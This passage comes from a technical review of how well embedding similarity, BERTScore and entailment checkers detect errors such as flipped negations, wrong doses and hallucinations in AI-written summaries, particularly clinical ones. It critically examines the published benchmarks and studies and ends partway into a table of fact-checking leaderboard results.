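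The sum covers the matching texts of every sentence in the batch, the group of examples the model processes together. Most of these texts belong to other sentences and act as negatives, or examples of what shouldn't match. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Random negatives are easy to separate from the matching text. In a batch of 64 pairs with a temperature of 0.05, if the matching text has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 63 have 0.1, the loss is about 0.00005, so training has almost nothing to correct. Adding the sentence's own negation as a negative, with a similarity of 0.9, raises the loss to about 2.1, and training then has to separate the sentence from its negation.

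This also happens in practice. *LLM2IR* (2026), which turns language models into search models, reports that without hard negatives (wrong texts that look right), the loss fell to zero after the first batch. This may be because the matching texts were overlapping pieces of the same document, so the model could recognise them by their shared words. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes the usual remedy of searching a collection for passages that score highly but don't answer the query. These passages are often difficult only because they share words or a topic with the query, and few will be copies of the right passage with one dose changed.

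Gao, Yao and Chen made the best-known early attempt to add contradictions to training. The unsupervised version of their method pairs each sentence with itself and randomly switches off different parts of the network for each copy, so it has no deliberately altered sentences. The supervised version uses natural language inference data, in which people wrote one statement that follows from a given sentence and another that is definitely false. The true statement serves as the match and the false one as a hard negative.

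Adding the false statements raised the correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2 (100 is perfect). The true statements probably helped too. They shared only 39% of their words with the original sentences, compared with 60% for a set of paired questions from Quora, so the model saw many examples of the same meaning in different words. This probably partly explains why embeddings tuned on inference data did so much better than general-purpose ones on SemAntoNeg.

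The gain of 1.3 points is small because the benchmark mostly rewards recognising the topic. *SimCSE* shows this more clearly in another experiment, which used contradictions as matches and so taught the model to place contradictory sentences close together. That model still scored 77.6. A developer who looked only at the score would think the model was moderately weaker, and would miss that it had learned to treat contradictions as matches.

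The wider benchmarks have a similar bias. Cao notes that MTEB gives most of its weight to search, classification and clustering, which mainly require recognising what a text is about.

### Is the information missing, or does it have too little weight?

Embeddings contain much of the information about negation. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, had a language model write 1,000 pairs of short sentences for each of several contrasts, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They embedded the sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, and combined three statistical tests to score how strongly each position in the vector responded to each contrast.

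In BERT's 768-number vectors, 13 positions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for negation. A simple classifier that used only the highest-scoring positions distinguished negated sentences from affirmative ones with about 93% accuracy with each model. Its accuracy on synonyms was only 53% to 70%, where 50% is chance. This is expected because neither sentence in a synonym pair has a special feature to detect.

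Cosine similarity can obscure such a strong signal. As a rough calculation, if all 768 positions contributed equally to the cosine and the 13 negation positions reversed their signs, the similarity would fall only from 1 to 1 − 2 × 13/768, or about 0.97. That is close to the toy model's result for adding "not" to a 12-word sentence.

But the test doesn't show that the models represent negation fully. Detecting "not" in a sentence is easier than working out what it negates, which a model must do to distinguish a note that reads "chest pain but no fever" from one that reads "fever but no chest pain". The test sentences were also very short, so "not" made up a large part of each one.

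Nastase and Merlo give a more general reason to distrust cosine similarity. With the model Electra, the vector of the special token was almost perpendicular to the average of the sentence's token vectors. Yet classifiers did about equally well with either one on a set of language tasks, and a system trained to recognise sentence structure from one kind of vector also worked on the other. Two vectors can therefore hold the same information and still have a low cosine. With RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together but performed quite differently. However, the researchers compared different embeddings of the same sentence, whereas a similarity check uses one kind of embedding to compare two different texts.

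The evidence for numbers is less encouraging. The linear probe that Opitz and Michail trained on measurements improved the average ranking score by only 3 points, so reweighting the vector recovered little. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows that the information exists at an earlier stage, since the value of whole numbers can be recovered with very high accuracy from language models' embeddings of single number tokens. The best probe, which assumed that the values follow a wave-like pattern, consistently beat the simpler ones.

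Two explanations fit these results. The model may lose the value when it combines the tokens into a sentence embedding, or the embedding may keep the value in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Cosine similarity would miss it in both cases, but a better similarity formula could recover it only in the second.

### Changing the weights

Cao's repair assumes that the information is present but has too little influence. It leaves the embedding model alone and learns how much weight each position in the vector should have. The training data consists of triples: a sentence *T*, a paraphrase *P* and a negation *N*. The cosine is a sum with one term per position, so it's possible to calculate how much each position helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation. For position *k*, this is

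*vₖ* = *Tₖ*·*Pₖ*/(‖*T*‖‖*P*‖) − *Tₖ*·*Nₖ*/(‖*T*‖‖*N*‖)

Cao averages *vₖ* over the triples, divides by the largest average, and turns the result into a weight:

*wₖ* = exp(*a*·*vₖ*) / Σ exp(*a*·*vᵢ*)

The setting *a* controls how much the weights differ. With *a* = 0, all positions count equally. With *a* = 4, the most helpful position gets about 55 times the weight of one that makes no difference. The method multiplies each vector by the weights, position by position, before computing the cosine.

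On the STS Benchmark test, where a model has to place the paraphrase closer than the negation, weighting raised the average accuracy of the eight embedding models from 77.25% to 81.93%, while their correlation with human ratings fell by only about one point. Gains ranged from 0.91 points for gte-base to 6.91 for bge-large. On average, the weighted models still placed the negation closer nearly one time in five.

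The same weights did little for SemAntoNeg, which combines negations with antonyms, raising accuracy only from 58.64% to 61.02%. When Cao instead learned the weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, average accuracy on the rest of the benchmark rose from 59.22% to 73.74%. So weights for plain "not" are not the best for other ways of reversing a meaning, and a developer would need examples of each. More examples added little, with the average reaching 75.08% with 500 and 75.18% with 1,000.

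The starting model also matters, because reweighting can only emphasise a signal that the model already has. All-mpnet-base-v2 reached only 45.22% with 200 examples, up from 32.1%, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a much larger model, rose from 81.78% to 87.43%.

The method takes little compute, however, because a system that already stores embeddings for search can keep them and apply the weights only when it checks a summary. Retraining the model would mean embedding every source text again.

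### Retraining on negated sentences

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 and named the result NegMPNet. They collected 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. Most of the negations came from a set of Wikipedia claims and their refutations, and others came from a rule-based tool that adds or removes "not", which Cao later used. They added human-rated translations and trained the model on the combined data for one pass.

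The test used DEMETR, a benchmark of translations that each contain one planted error. The table shows how much an error lowers the similarity score. For scale, an unrelated translation gives a value of about 1.

| Planted error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Retraining worked well for negation and helped somewhat with antonyms, which rarely involve the word "not". It made no real difference to numbers, and it cut sensitivity to replaced names by two-thirds. If drug names behave like the names in this test, a developer who adopted NegMPNet to catch reversed symptoms would probably miss more wrong drug names than before. Anschütz and colleagues acknowledge that the model fails on most other planted errors and needs further work before anyone uses it directly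 as an evaluation metric.

The average MTEB score fell only from 58.78 to 57.16, which the researchers take as a sign that general quality survived, but scores for some types of task changed much more. Classification improved from 65.07 to 70.83, while search fell from 43.10 to 36.12. On SciFact, which tests the search for evidence about scientific claims, the score dropped from 65.57 to 30.83. On BIOSSES, the set of biomedical sentence pairs that Blagec and colleagues used, it dropped from 80.43 to 64.45. Those two results matter more than the average for checking medical summaries.

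Truong and colleagues tried a wider range of negations. To build their training set, HedgeTriple, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of a set of ordinary sentences with four kinds of negation: negated verbs, words such as "no" and "never", prefixes and suffixes such as "non-", and words with the opposite meaning. GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, such as "I will probably go to school". They used the hedged versions as matches for the original and the negations as hard negatives. After filtering, they had 248,000 triples from 31,000 sentences.

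They used these to retrain all-mpnet-base-v2 and called the result HedgeMPNet. With the original model, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to a sentence saying that there is no doubt global warming is real. After retraining, the first score fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

HedgeMPNet raised accuracy from 8.10% to 40.56% on NevIR, a benchmark where a model ranks two contrasting passages for each of two queries. NegMPNet reached 18.08%. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of negations in their data, since NegMPNet's data mostly contained simple ones. Guessing would score 25%, so HedgeMPNet has some ability to handle negation, but it still gets most items wrong.

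HedgeMPNet lost about as much search performance as NegMPNet, with its MTEB search score falling from 43.10 to 35.75. Training on different parts of the data showed that the loss came from the negation examples. On a smaller selection of MTEB datasets, the original model scored 48.46 for search. Training on negation examples alone lowered this to 30.88, whereas training on hedging examples alone gave 48.79 but barely improved the NevIR score.

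Using hedged sentences as matches in training creates a problem for clinical text. "The patient has pneumonia" and "the patient probably has pneumonia" are different findings, and a summary that turns the second into the first is unfaithful. HedgeTriple trains a model to place such sentences close together. Truong and colleagues wanted a negation to score lower than a hedge, which is reasonable, but a check with a single threshold may then pass the overconfident summary.

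Retrained models can still be useful despite the loss of search quality. A developer can use the original model to find the nearest source chunk and the retrained one to score the match. This requires two sets of vectors, and the score still depends on the original model finding the right chunk.

### Retraining on ontology triplets

The largest gain came from a different kind of error. In *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026) took statements from 163 ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations, such as the Gene Ontology for biological terms. They had a language model write a paraphrase of each statement, along with a false statement that reuses most of the original's words. For example, one original statement is that an online gaming account is a subclass of an online account, and the false version is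 that it is a subclass of an agent.

This produced 171,007 triplets. A model succeeds on a triplet if it places the paraphrase closer to the original than it places the false statement. The researchers also reported results on hard cases, where the false statement's wording is especially close to the original's. They kept the test ontologies separate from the training ones and retrained two popular models with a loss that is zero only if the paraphrase is closer to the original than the false statement is, by at least 0.3.

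| Model | All triplets, before | All triplets, after | Hard cases, before | Hard cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.657 | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.955 |
| MPNet | 0.636 | 0.985 | 0.427 | 0.972 |

No untrained model came close. The best, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, scored 0.739, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.388. Evidently, a small embedding model can learn to separate near-identical sentences if its training includes enough of them.

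But the skill helped little in related tasks. One task was to find each concept's parent in an ontology. On the Gene Ontology, MPNet ranked the right parent in its top ten 18.3% of the time before retraining and 11.5% afterwards. Retraining slightly improved the matching of equivalent concepts between some pairs of ontologies and slightly worsened it between others. A version that measured distance in a curved space designed for hierarchies did slightly better on both tasks, but most of its gains were also small.

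Babaei Giglou and colleagues suspect that the models partly learned to recognise the pattern of the planted errors. The test ontologies were new, but the same language model, given the same instructions, wrote the false statements for both training and testing. A medical check trained on artificially corrupted notes could have the same problem, so a score of 98% on more notes from the same generator would be weak evidence that it catches the errors an AI scribe makes.

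As in Cao's negation test, the models only had to rank the right text above the wrong one. None of the researchers tested their repaired models with a fixed threshold on clinical summaries.

### Why a repair for one error may not help with another

Contrastive training teaches a model to separate only the kinds of text that its examples contrast. If every hard negative adds or removes a "not", the model can reduce its loss by responding more strongly to negation, but those examples don't penalise it for placing 5 mg close to 50 mg. It may even become less sensitive to other details, as NegMPNet did with names.

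*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found a similar trade-off. After retraining on pairs of equivalent concepts, a model scored a near-perfect 0.980 on a negation test, where 0.5 is chance. But the share of short paraphrases it found among its ten best matches fell from 0.704 to 0.656. The measured number of independent directions the vectors use stayed at about 247, which the researchers take as evidence that retraining rearranged the space without expanding it.

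In the toy model, making negations easier to detect can make a wrong drug name harder to detect. Suppose training makes the vector for "not" four times as long as the others. Adding "not" to a 12-word sentence now lowers the cosine to 0.65, just below the paraphrase's 0.67. But in a 12-word sentence that already contains "not", replacing a drug name now gives a cosine of 26/27, or 0.96, instead of 0.92.

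Training on errors in negations, doses, names and roles together might work better than the separate repairs, but none of these studies tried it. Good examples would be hard to produce. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* reports that simply adding negative examples written by a language model often fails and can make search worse, because some of them drift off topic or are too vague.

There is also a limit on how many words can strongly affect the similarity at once. In the toy model, replacing a word lowers the cosine by that word's share of the vector's squared length, and the shares add up to 1. Eight of the nine words in "Stop warfarin and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily" affect the patient's treatment. If those eight had equal shares and "and" had none, a wrong dose would lower the similarity by only 0.125, to 0.875. Real models are less constrained because one word can change the vectors of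 all the others, but they must still fit into the embedding, in advance, every detail that a summary might get wrong.

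## How do similarity checks perform on real model errors?

Similarity checks catch errors that change the subject but miss most others. Sinha tested one detector on four sets of errors and found false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, depending on where the errors came from. Several other studies report that similarity scores agree fairly well with people's ratings. These findings are compatible because a score can track the general quality of many summaries and still miss a wrong dose in one of them.

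### Counting false alarms at a fixed catch rate

A detector can always catch more errors by flagging more text, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Sinha therefore aimed for a catch rate of 95% on every set and compared the false alarms. The method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect several hundred answers with known errors.
2. Score each one, with a higher score for a poorer match with the source.
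3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that about 5% of them fall below it. With 600 answers, the threshold is the 31st-lowest score.
4. Flag any new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

If new errors resemble the collected ones, this procedure catches about 95% of them however bad the score is. Random scores would also catch about 95% of the errors, but they would flag about 95% of the faithful answers too. A useful score has to flag far fewer faithful answers.

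Sinha's score averages the nearest-chunk distance, an entailment model's judgment, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the source.

| Test set | Errors | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | mistakes in biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | mistakes by six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
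| HaluEval | wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they belong to a different question. They averaged 0.493 on Sinha's score, while faithful answers averaged 0.110, and the two groups did not overlap. A developer who tested a check only on errors like these would think it was nearly perfect.

On HaluEval, the wrong answers had an average score of 0.332 and the faithful ones 0.302, a gap much smaller than the spread within either group. The detector flagged every faithful answer, so it did slightly worse than random numbers would. Using only the distance from the nearest chunk gave the same result, and so did switching to OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large model.

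RAGTruth is the closest of the four to a summary check because some of its texts are summaries. The false-alarm rate for those was 90%. But the whole RAGTruth result is based on 65 faithful test cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 77% to 94.5%. The detector may be slightly better than random numbers on RAGTruth, but not by enough to be useful.

### Which of Sinha's conclusions hold up?

Sinha argues that the errors in HaluEval are detectable because an LLM judge had a false-alarm rate of only 7%. But the judge caught only 67% of the errors, while the embedding detector was required to catch 95%. Sinha used GPT-4o-mini as the judge but calls it GPT-4 in the abstract, and reports its false-alarm rate as 11% in an appendix without explaining the difference.

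For a fairer comparison, Sinha estimated that if the embedding detector also caught only 67% of errors, its false-alarm rate would still be about 78%. Suppose 31 of 100 clinical notes contain an error, roughly the share in the audit by Fox and colleagues, and that the HaluEval rates apply to them. Both methods would catch 21 of the 31 bad notes, but the judge would flag about 5 of the 69 good notes and the embedding detector about 54. The judge is clearly better, but it misses a third of the errors, so Sinha overstates its accuracy by calling it a "gold standard".

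Sinha also concludes that false alarms on HaluEval stay above 90% at any threshold, but the 78% estimate contradicts this. Every reported threshold catches at least 67% of the errors. A threshold that flags fewer answers might catch a few gross errors with few false alarms, but Sinha reports no results in that range. At the thresholds Sinha tested, the detector did worse than chance. For example, when it caught 81% of the wrong answers, it flagged 90% of the faithful ones.

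Sinha's own averages show that hallucinations score higher than faithful text on both HaluEval and WikiBio, which contradicts the claim that the two sets run in opposite directions. On WikiBio, hallucinations average 0.162 and faithful text 0.066, a wider gap than on HaluEval. The 50% false-alarm rate is also shaky, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves at most 19 or so faithful ones. The detector's accuracy of 91.6% is no better than the 92% it would get by flagging every biography.

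Sinha uses the contrast between the two sets to argue that better models make errors that are harder for embeddings to detect. In a manual review of 30 examples from each set, 73% of the WikiBio errors were invented biographical facts, such as awards, while 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle rewordings or inferences. The idea is plausible, but the sets also differ in task, since WikiBio contains biographies and HaluEval contains answers to questions. HaluEval's errors were also deliberate, because ChatGPT was asked to write plausible wrong answers. In RAGTruth, where the models do the same tasks, the false-alarm rate shows no clear trend. It was 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral and 86% for Llama 2, with only about 20 faithful cases for each.

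Although the paper's title refers to "certified limits", the mathematical guarantee covers only the share of errors caught. The false-alarm rates were measured on four datasets, none of which consists of clinical notes. These scores failed on these errors, but that doesn't prove that every embedding must fail. Sinha's distance measure also compares the whole answer with each chunk, so a sentence-by-sentence check could behave differently. The entailment score also had a 100% false-alarm rate on HaluEval, so some of the failure may come from the difficulty of that dataset and the demanding 95% target.

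### Other results from 2026

Later studies found similar weaknesses in other kinds of text. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues tested cosine similarity as a baseline for detecting hallucinations. The language model Llama 2 answered 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD v2 dataset. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Simple word overlap scored 0.42, and a detector trained on Llama 2's internal activations reached 0.86.

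Wrong answers may have scored higher on similarity than correct ones because SQuAD v2 includes questions that the passage can't answer. The right response to those questions is to decline, and a refusal doesn't resemble the passage or a typical answer. The result is weak evidence about summary checks, though, because another language model assigned the training and test labels. Salehmohamed and colleagues also describe the baseline as answer matching, so it may have compared answers with reference answers instead of the source passages.

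In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, a much larger comparison, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, events and other entities. An LLM judge decided whether each response contained at least one specific, correct fact about the right entity. Li and Shi also measured how similar each response was to a reference text of 100 to 200 words.

The 84,518 responses that the judge accepted had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference, and the 43,831 that it rejected averaged 0.80. The two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The worst cases were confident, entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Such a biography can still get a high similarity score just by describing the right field of research.

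However, these averages don't cleanly separate true responses from false ones. One correct fact was enough for the judge to accept a response, so an accepted biography may contain errors, and some rejected ones may be vague rather than wrong. Still, a typical rejected response would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, found the same pattern in health advice. They asked GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 48 health topics and compared the answers with pages from sources such as the World Health Organization. They measured similarity with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and looked for contradictions with an entailment model. For Gemini, 14.6% of answers were similar to the reference but apparently contradicted it, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4 and 64.6% for Claude.

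Those figures probably overstate the error rate. No clinician judged the contradictions, and Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that entailment models often rate accurate answers as neutral. They counted an answer as a likely contradiction if its factual-consistency score was below 0.5, which could include many neutral answers. The models that wrote the answers also had no source to summarise, so an answer could differ from the reference by covering other points.

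One of their examples doesn't depend on the entailment model. GPT-4 defined high blood pressure in general terms and left out nearly all the specific medical details in the reference, but its answer still had a similarity of 0.73, enough to pass Guardrails AI's similar_to_document validator at its default settings.

### BERTScore and metrics for radiology reports

Researchers often evaluate summaries with BERTScore, which compares token embeddings. It matches each token in the summary to the most similar token in a reference text and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages.

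This avoids compressing a whole text into one vector, but averaging over tokens causes a similar problem. Suppose 99 tokens in a 100-token report match the reference perfectly and the last one, a wrong measurement, has a best match of 0.7. The report's average is 0.997, higher than the 0.93 for a faithful rewrite in which every token has a best match of 0.93.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in their *ReEvalMed* tests of radiology metrics. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite reports with either a serious error or a harmless change, and clinicians checked all 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports. A good metric should score serious errors lower than harmless changes, but seven of the nine metrics scored them higher on average. The table shows five of the nine.

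| Metric | What it compares | Serious errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | token vectors | 97.31 | 92.99 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 78.48 | 41.89 |
| RadGraph-F1 | extracted findings and their relations | 81.35 | 58.56 |
| CheXbert-F1 | labels for 14 chest conditions | 87.68 | 90.41 |
| GREEN | errors found by a language model | 74.30 | 74.76 |

BERTScore also gave serious errors higher scores than harmless rewordings, both for negations and for sizes and distances. Reports with a serious negation error averaged 97.72, while those with a harmless rewording of a negation averaged 88.91. For sizes and distances, the averages were 99.12 and 93.81. Only CheXbert-F1 and GREEN scored serious errors lower, and the margins were small.

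The design of the test exaggerates the problem. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the reports with serious errors but often cut it from the harmless pairs, so that harmless changes wouldn't score well just because the rest of the report matched. This made the harmless changes a larger part of the text, so the two columns differ in text length as well as in the seriousness of the changes.

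In a second test, they rewrote four reports at five levels of severity. Every metric gave higher scores to reports with one serious error than to reports with minor, clinically harmless inaccuracies. One harmless version changed "mild cardiomegaly" to "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", while a serious one moved findings to the wrong lobes of the lungs. The harmless version changed more words. Scores fell when a report had about three serious errors, then rose again for reports that contradicted themselves, since one inserted sentence can create a contradiction.

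Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the examples they chose, and four reports are too few to estimate how often it happens. But the same conditions arise whenever an LLM rewords most of a note and gets one dose wrong.

### Detectors that report success

Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) had better results by using embeddings in a different way. In *CHECKEMBED*, they ask a language model the same question several times, embed each answer and measure how similar the answers are to one another. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary, so a high average similarity with little variation suggests that the answers are reliable.

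The method was tested on WikiBio, where people had rated each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or very inaccurate. Its scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.76 with the average ratings of the biographies, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o used as a judge. It also ran at least 30 times faster than the closest competing method, which uses an entailment model.

But WikiBio was also the easiest set of real model errors in Sinha's study. A detector can do well on it by estimating how much of a biography is wrong, which is easier than finding one error. On legal summaries with one to ten planted mistakes, Besta and colleagues' scores became clearly distinctive only above five. Their method could detect even a single mistake in scientific descriptions, so the result depends on the text.

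The method also never compares an answer with its source, so if a model misreads a dose the same way every time, its summaries will agree with one another and the error will look reliable. A developer could use the method to find passages where the model is unsure, but not to establish that a summary is faithful.

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, report 66% accuracy in classifying answers as hallucinated or genuine using the distances between keyword embeddings. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before that period, so they labelled all of its answers as hallucinated and all of Llama 3's as genuine. Their method classifies a new answer by calculating its distance from both groups.

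The method may therefore have learned to tell the two models apart, since they could differ in style and vocabulary even when both are right. Ricco and colleagues also concede that some of Llama 3's answers may be wrong. The 66% is the best result from many combinations of settings, and other published combinations scored as low as 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The method has no source text to compare against, so even a stronger result would be weak evidence on whether a similarity check works on summaries.

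### Where similarity scores agree with people

The best medical evidence in favour of similarity scores comes from a pilot study in Moscow, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna et al., 2025). Six open language models each summarised the same 30 patient records for radiologists. Doctors rated the 180 summaries on six criteria and wrote a reference summary for each record. BERTScore then compared the models' summaries with the doctors'.

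BERTScore's rank correlation with the doctors' ratings was 0.57 for relevance and 0.53 for completeness. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that it tracked the doctors' ratings better than their LLM judge, a compressed version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. In a separate analysis, the difference for relevance was small, at 0.61 versus 0.59. The published figures for completeness and redundancy in that analysis are identical, which looks like a copying mistake, so the evidence for a wider advantage is uncertain.

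BERTScore's rank correlation with doctors' hallucination ratings was only 0.23. Together, BERTScore, all the other metrics and the judge's ratings explained less than 13% of the variation in the doctors' ratings. In one set of 30 summaries, doctors found nine hallucinations, while two small judge models found only two each. The judge also missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C. These results give no reason to rely on BERTScore for finding errors, though larger judges might do better than the ones tested.

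BERTScore also needed a summary written by a doctor, and a hospital that already had one for each patient wouldn't need the model's summary. The method is suitable for comparing models on a fixed test set but not for checking new notes as they arrive.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested automatic scores without reference summaries, using short, LLM-written hotel highlights from the booking company trivago. About 20 people judged whether each of 120 highlights contained an error, and the researchers compared the scores with the share of people who found one. The simplest score, word overlap between the highlight and the hotel's description, had a correlation of 0.63. BERTScore reached 0.57, and a recent entailment model did best with 0.67.

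By contrast, the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual model, reached just 0.12. Schmidtová and colleagues explain that similarity stays high because the highlight and the description are about the same hotel, and a small unsupported detail hardly changes the score. Their study therefore gives much more support to word counting than to embedding similarity checks.

Word overlap probably did well because an invented detail usually adds new words. To test people's attention, the researchers added views of the Hudson River to an example about a hotel in Dubai, and the hotel's description doesn't mention a river. Overlap can't detect the swapped drugs in the discharge note, and Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation can also distort its scores.

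### How a good average can hide a fatal error

A correlation measures how well a score orders a whole collection of texts, so a few disastrous mistakes may hardly affect it. Suppose five of 100 summaries are excellent except for one fatal error each, such as a dose ten times too high. Doctors rank those five at the bottom. A similarity score ranks them at the top because everything else in them matches the source, but it orders the other 95 exactly as the doctors do.

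The rank correlation can be worked out from the difference *d* between each summary's two ranks:

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If a similarity check ranked 100 summaries correctly, except that it put the five with fatal errors at the top instead of the bottom, each of those five would be 95 places off and each of the others would be five places off. The squared differences would sum to 5 × 95² + 95 × 5² = 47,500, giving a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, higher than any correlation in the Moscow or trivago studies. A hospital that reviewed the 95 lowest-scoring summaries would still find none of the five. If only one summary had a fatal error and was misplaced in this way, the correlation would be 0.94.

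No real score orders 95 summaries perfectly, but the example resembles what Li and colleagues found, because a single serious error leaves most of a report unchanged. It also helps explain why BERTScore can work well for comparing models. The six summarisers in the Moscow study ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the doctors' average relevance ratings for them ranged from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 5. Weak models tend to omit a lot and go off topic, which a similarity score can detect.

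Expert ratings are an imperfect standard too. Li and colleagues measured how well six radiologists agreed on the number of serious errors in a widely used set of radiology reports. The average correlation between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the group of reports. A moderate correlation with such counts may be close to the best a metric can achieve on this data, but it doesn't show how many dangerous reports the metric misses. To find that out, a developer has to test the metric on reports with a single serious error and count how many it flags.

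## Do entailment checks catch what similarity misses?

Entailment checks catch many of the errors that similarity checks miss, because the model processes the source and the summary together and can compare a "no" or a number directly. But on the main public benchmark, two fast commercial checkers still pass about a third of unsupported statements, and a stricter system that catches more of them wrongly flags almost a fifth of the supported ones.

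### How an entailment model reads two texts

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis, which in a summary check are a passage from the source and a sentence from the summary. The model joins them into one sequence and computes each token's vector from all the tokens in both texts. The vector for "pain" in "Patient has chest pain" can therefore reflect the "no" in "Patient has no chest pain". An embedding model processes each text separately, so a similarity check compares only the finished vectors.

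The model outputs a probability for each of three verdicts. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) defines them in terms of possible situations. The premise supports the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true. The two contradict each other if no situation makes both true. Otherwise the verdict is neutral.

A summary sentence is faithful only if the source supports it, so a check should flag neutral sentences as well as contradictions. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu et al., 2022) divides unfaithful statements into the same two types. "Patient has chest pain" contradicts the discharge note, while "Patient has diabetes" is unsupported because the note never mentions diabetes.

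By these definitions, a perfect model would judge the discharge-note summaries as follows.

| Summary sentence | Source sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is free of chest pain. | Patient has no chest pain. | support |
| Switch from warfarin to apixaban, 5 mg two times a day. | Stop warfarin and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. | support |
| Patient has chest pain. | Patient has no chest pain. | contradiction |
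| Stop warfarin and start apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. | Stop warfarin and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. | contradiction |
| Stop apixaban and start warfarin 5 mg twice daily. | Stop warfarin and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. | contradiction |

These verdicts separate the paraphrase from all three corrupted summaries, which no threshold on the word-count similarity could do. Real models only approximate them.

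### From sentences to a whole summary

The usual scoring rule gives each summary sentence the support probability of its best source passage:

score of sentence *i* = max *P*(support | passage *j*, sentence *i*), taken over all passages *j*

The score of the summary is then either the average or the minimum of its sentence scores.

Suppose a model gives the false sentence "Patient has chest pain" a best support probability of 0.02 and the correct sentence about the drugs 0.98. The average is 0.50 and the minimum is 0.02. With nine correct sentences alongside the false one, each scoring 0.98, the average rises to 0.88 while the minimum stays at 0.02. A check that uses the average can therefore pass a summary with one dangerous error, much as BERTScore did.

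Taking the minimum sentence score also produces false alarms. If a model wrongly rejects 11% of supported sentences, roughly the rate of the fast checkers described below, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 69% of faithful ten-sentence summaries. Showing the doctor the flagged sentence is more practical than rejecting the whole note.

Scoring a sentence by its best-supporting passage can also hide a contradiction. If a hospital record lists chest pain on Monday and none on Friday, Monday's entry fully supports the false sentence "Patient has chest pain" in Friday's summary. Flagging any sentence that some passage contradicts would catch this error, but it would also flag true statements about Friday that conflict with Monday's entry.

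### From SummaC to the checkers of 2026

Laban and colleagues found that models trained on pairs of sentences did badly with whole documents, so in SummaC (2022) they applied the sentence-by-sentence rule to summaries. Honovich and colleagues released TRUE (2022), a benchmark that combined human-labelled datasets so that researchers could compare checkers on the same texts. Zha and colleagues trained AlignScore (2023) on data from several tasks, including inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. Tang and colleagues showed with MiniCheck (2024) that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at checking claims against a source.

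Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, now the standard benchmark. Its test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim has a source document and a human label of supported or unsupported, so contradictions and neutral statements both count as unsupported. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Guessing scores 50%. The leaderboard averages the results for the 11 datasets.

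In 2026, "decision models" took the top places on the leaderboard. These models answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text, and they handle many other tasks. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared their own system, which combines two decision models and a general language model, with the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. The table also includes the October 2025 score that *HalluGuard* gives for Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight language model.

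| System | Developer | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | RAGTruth |
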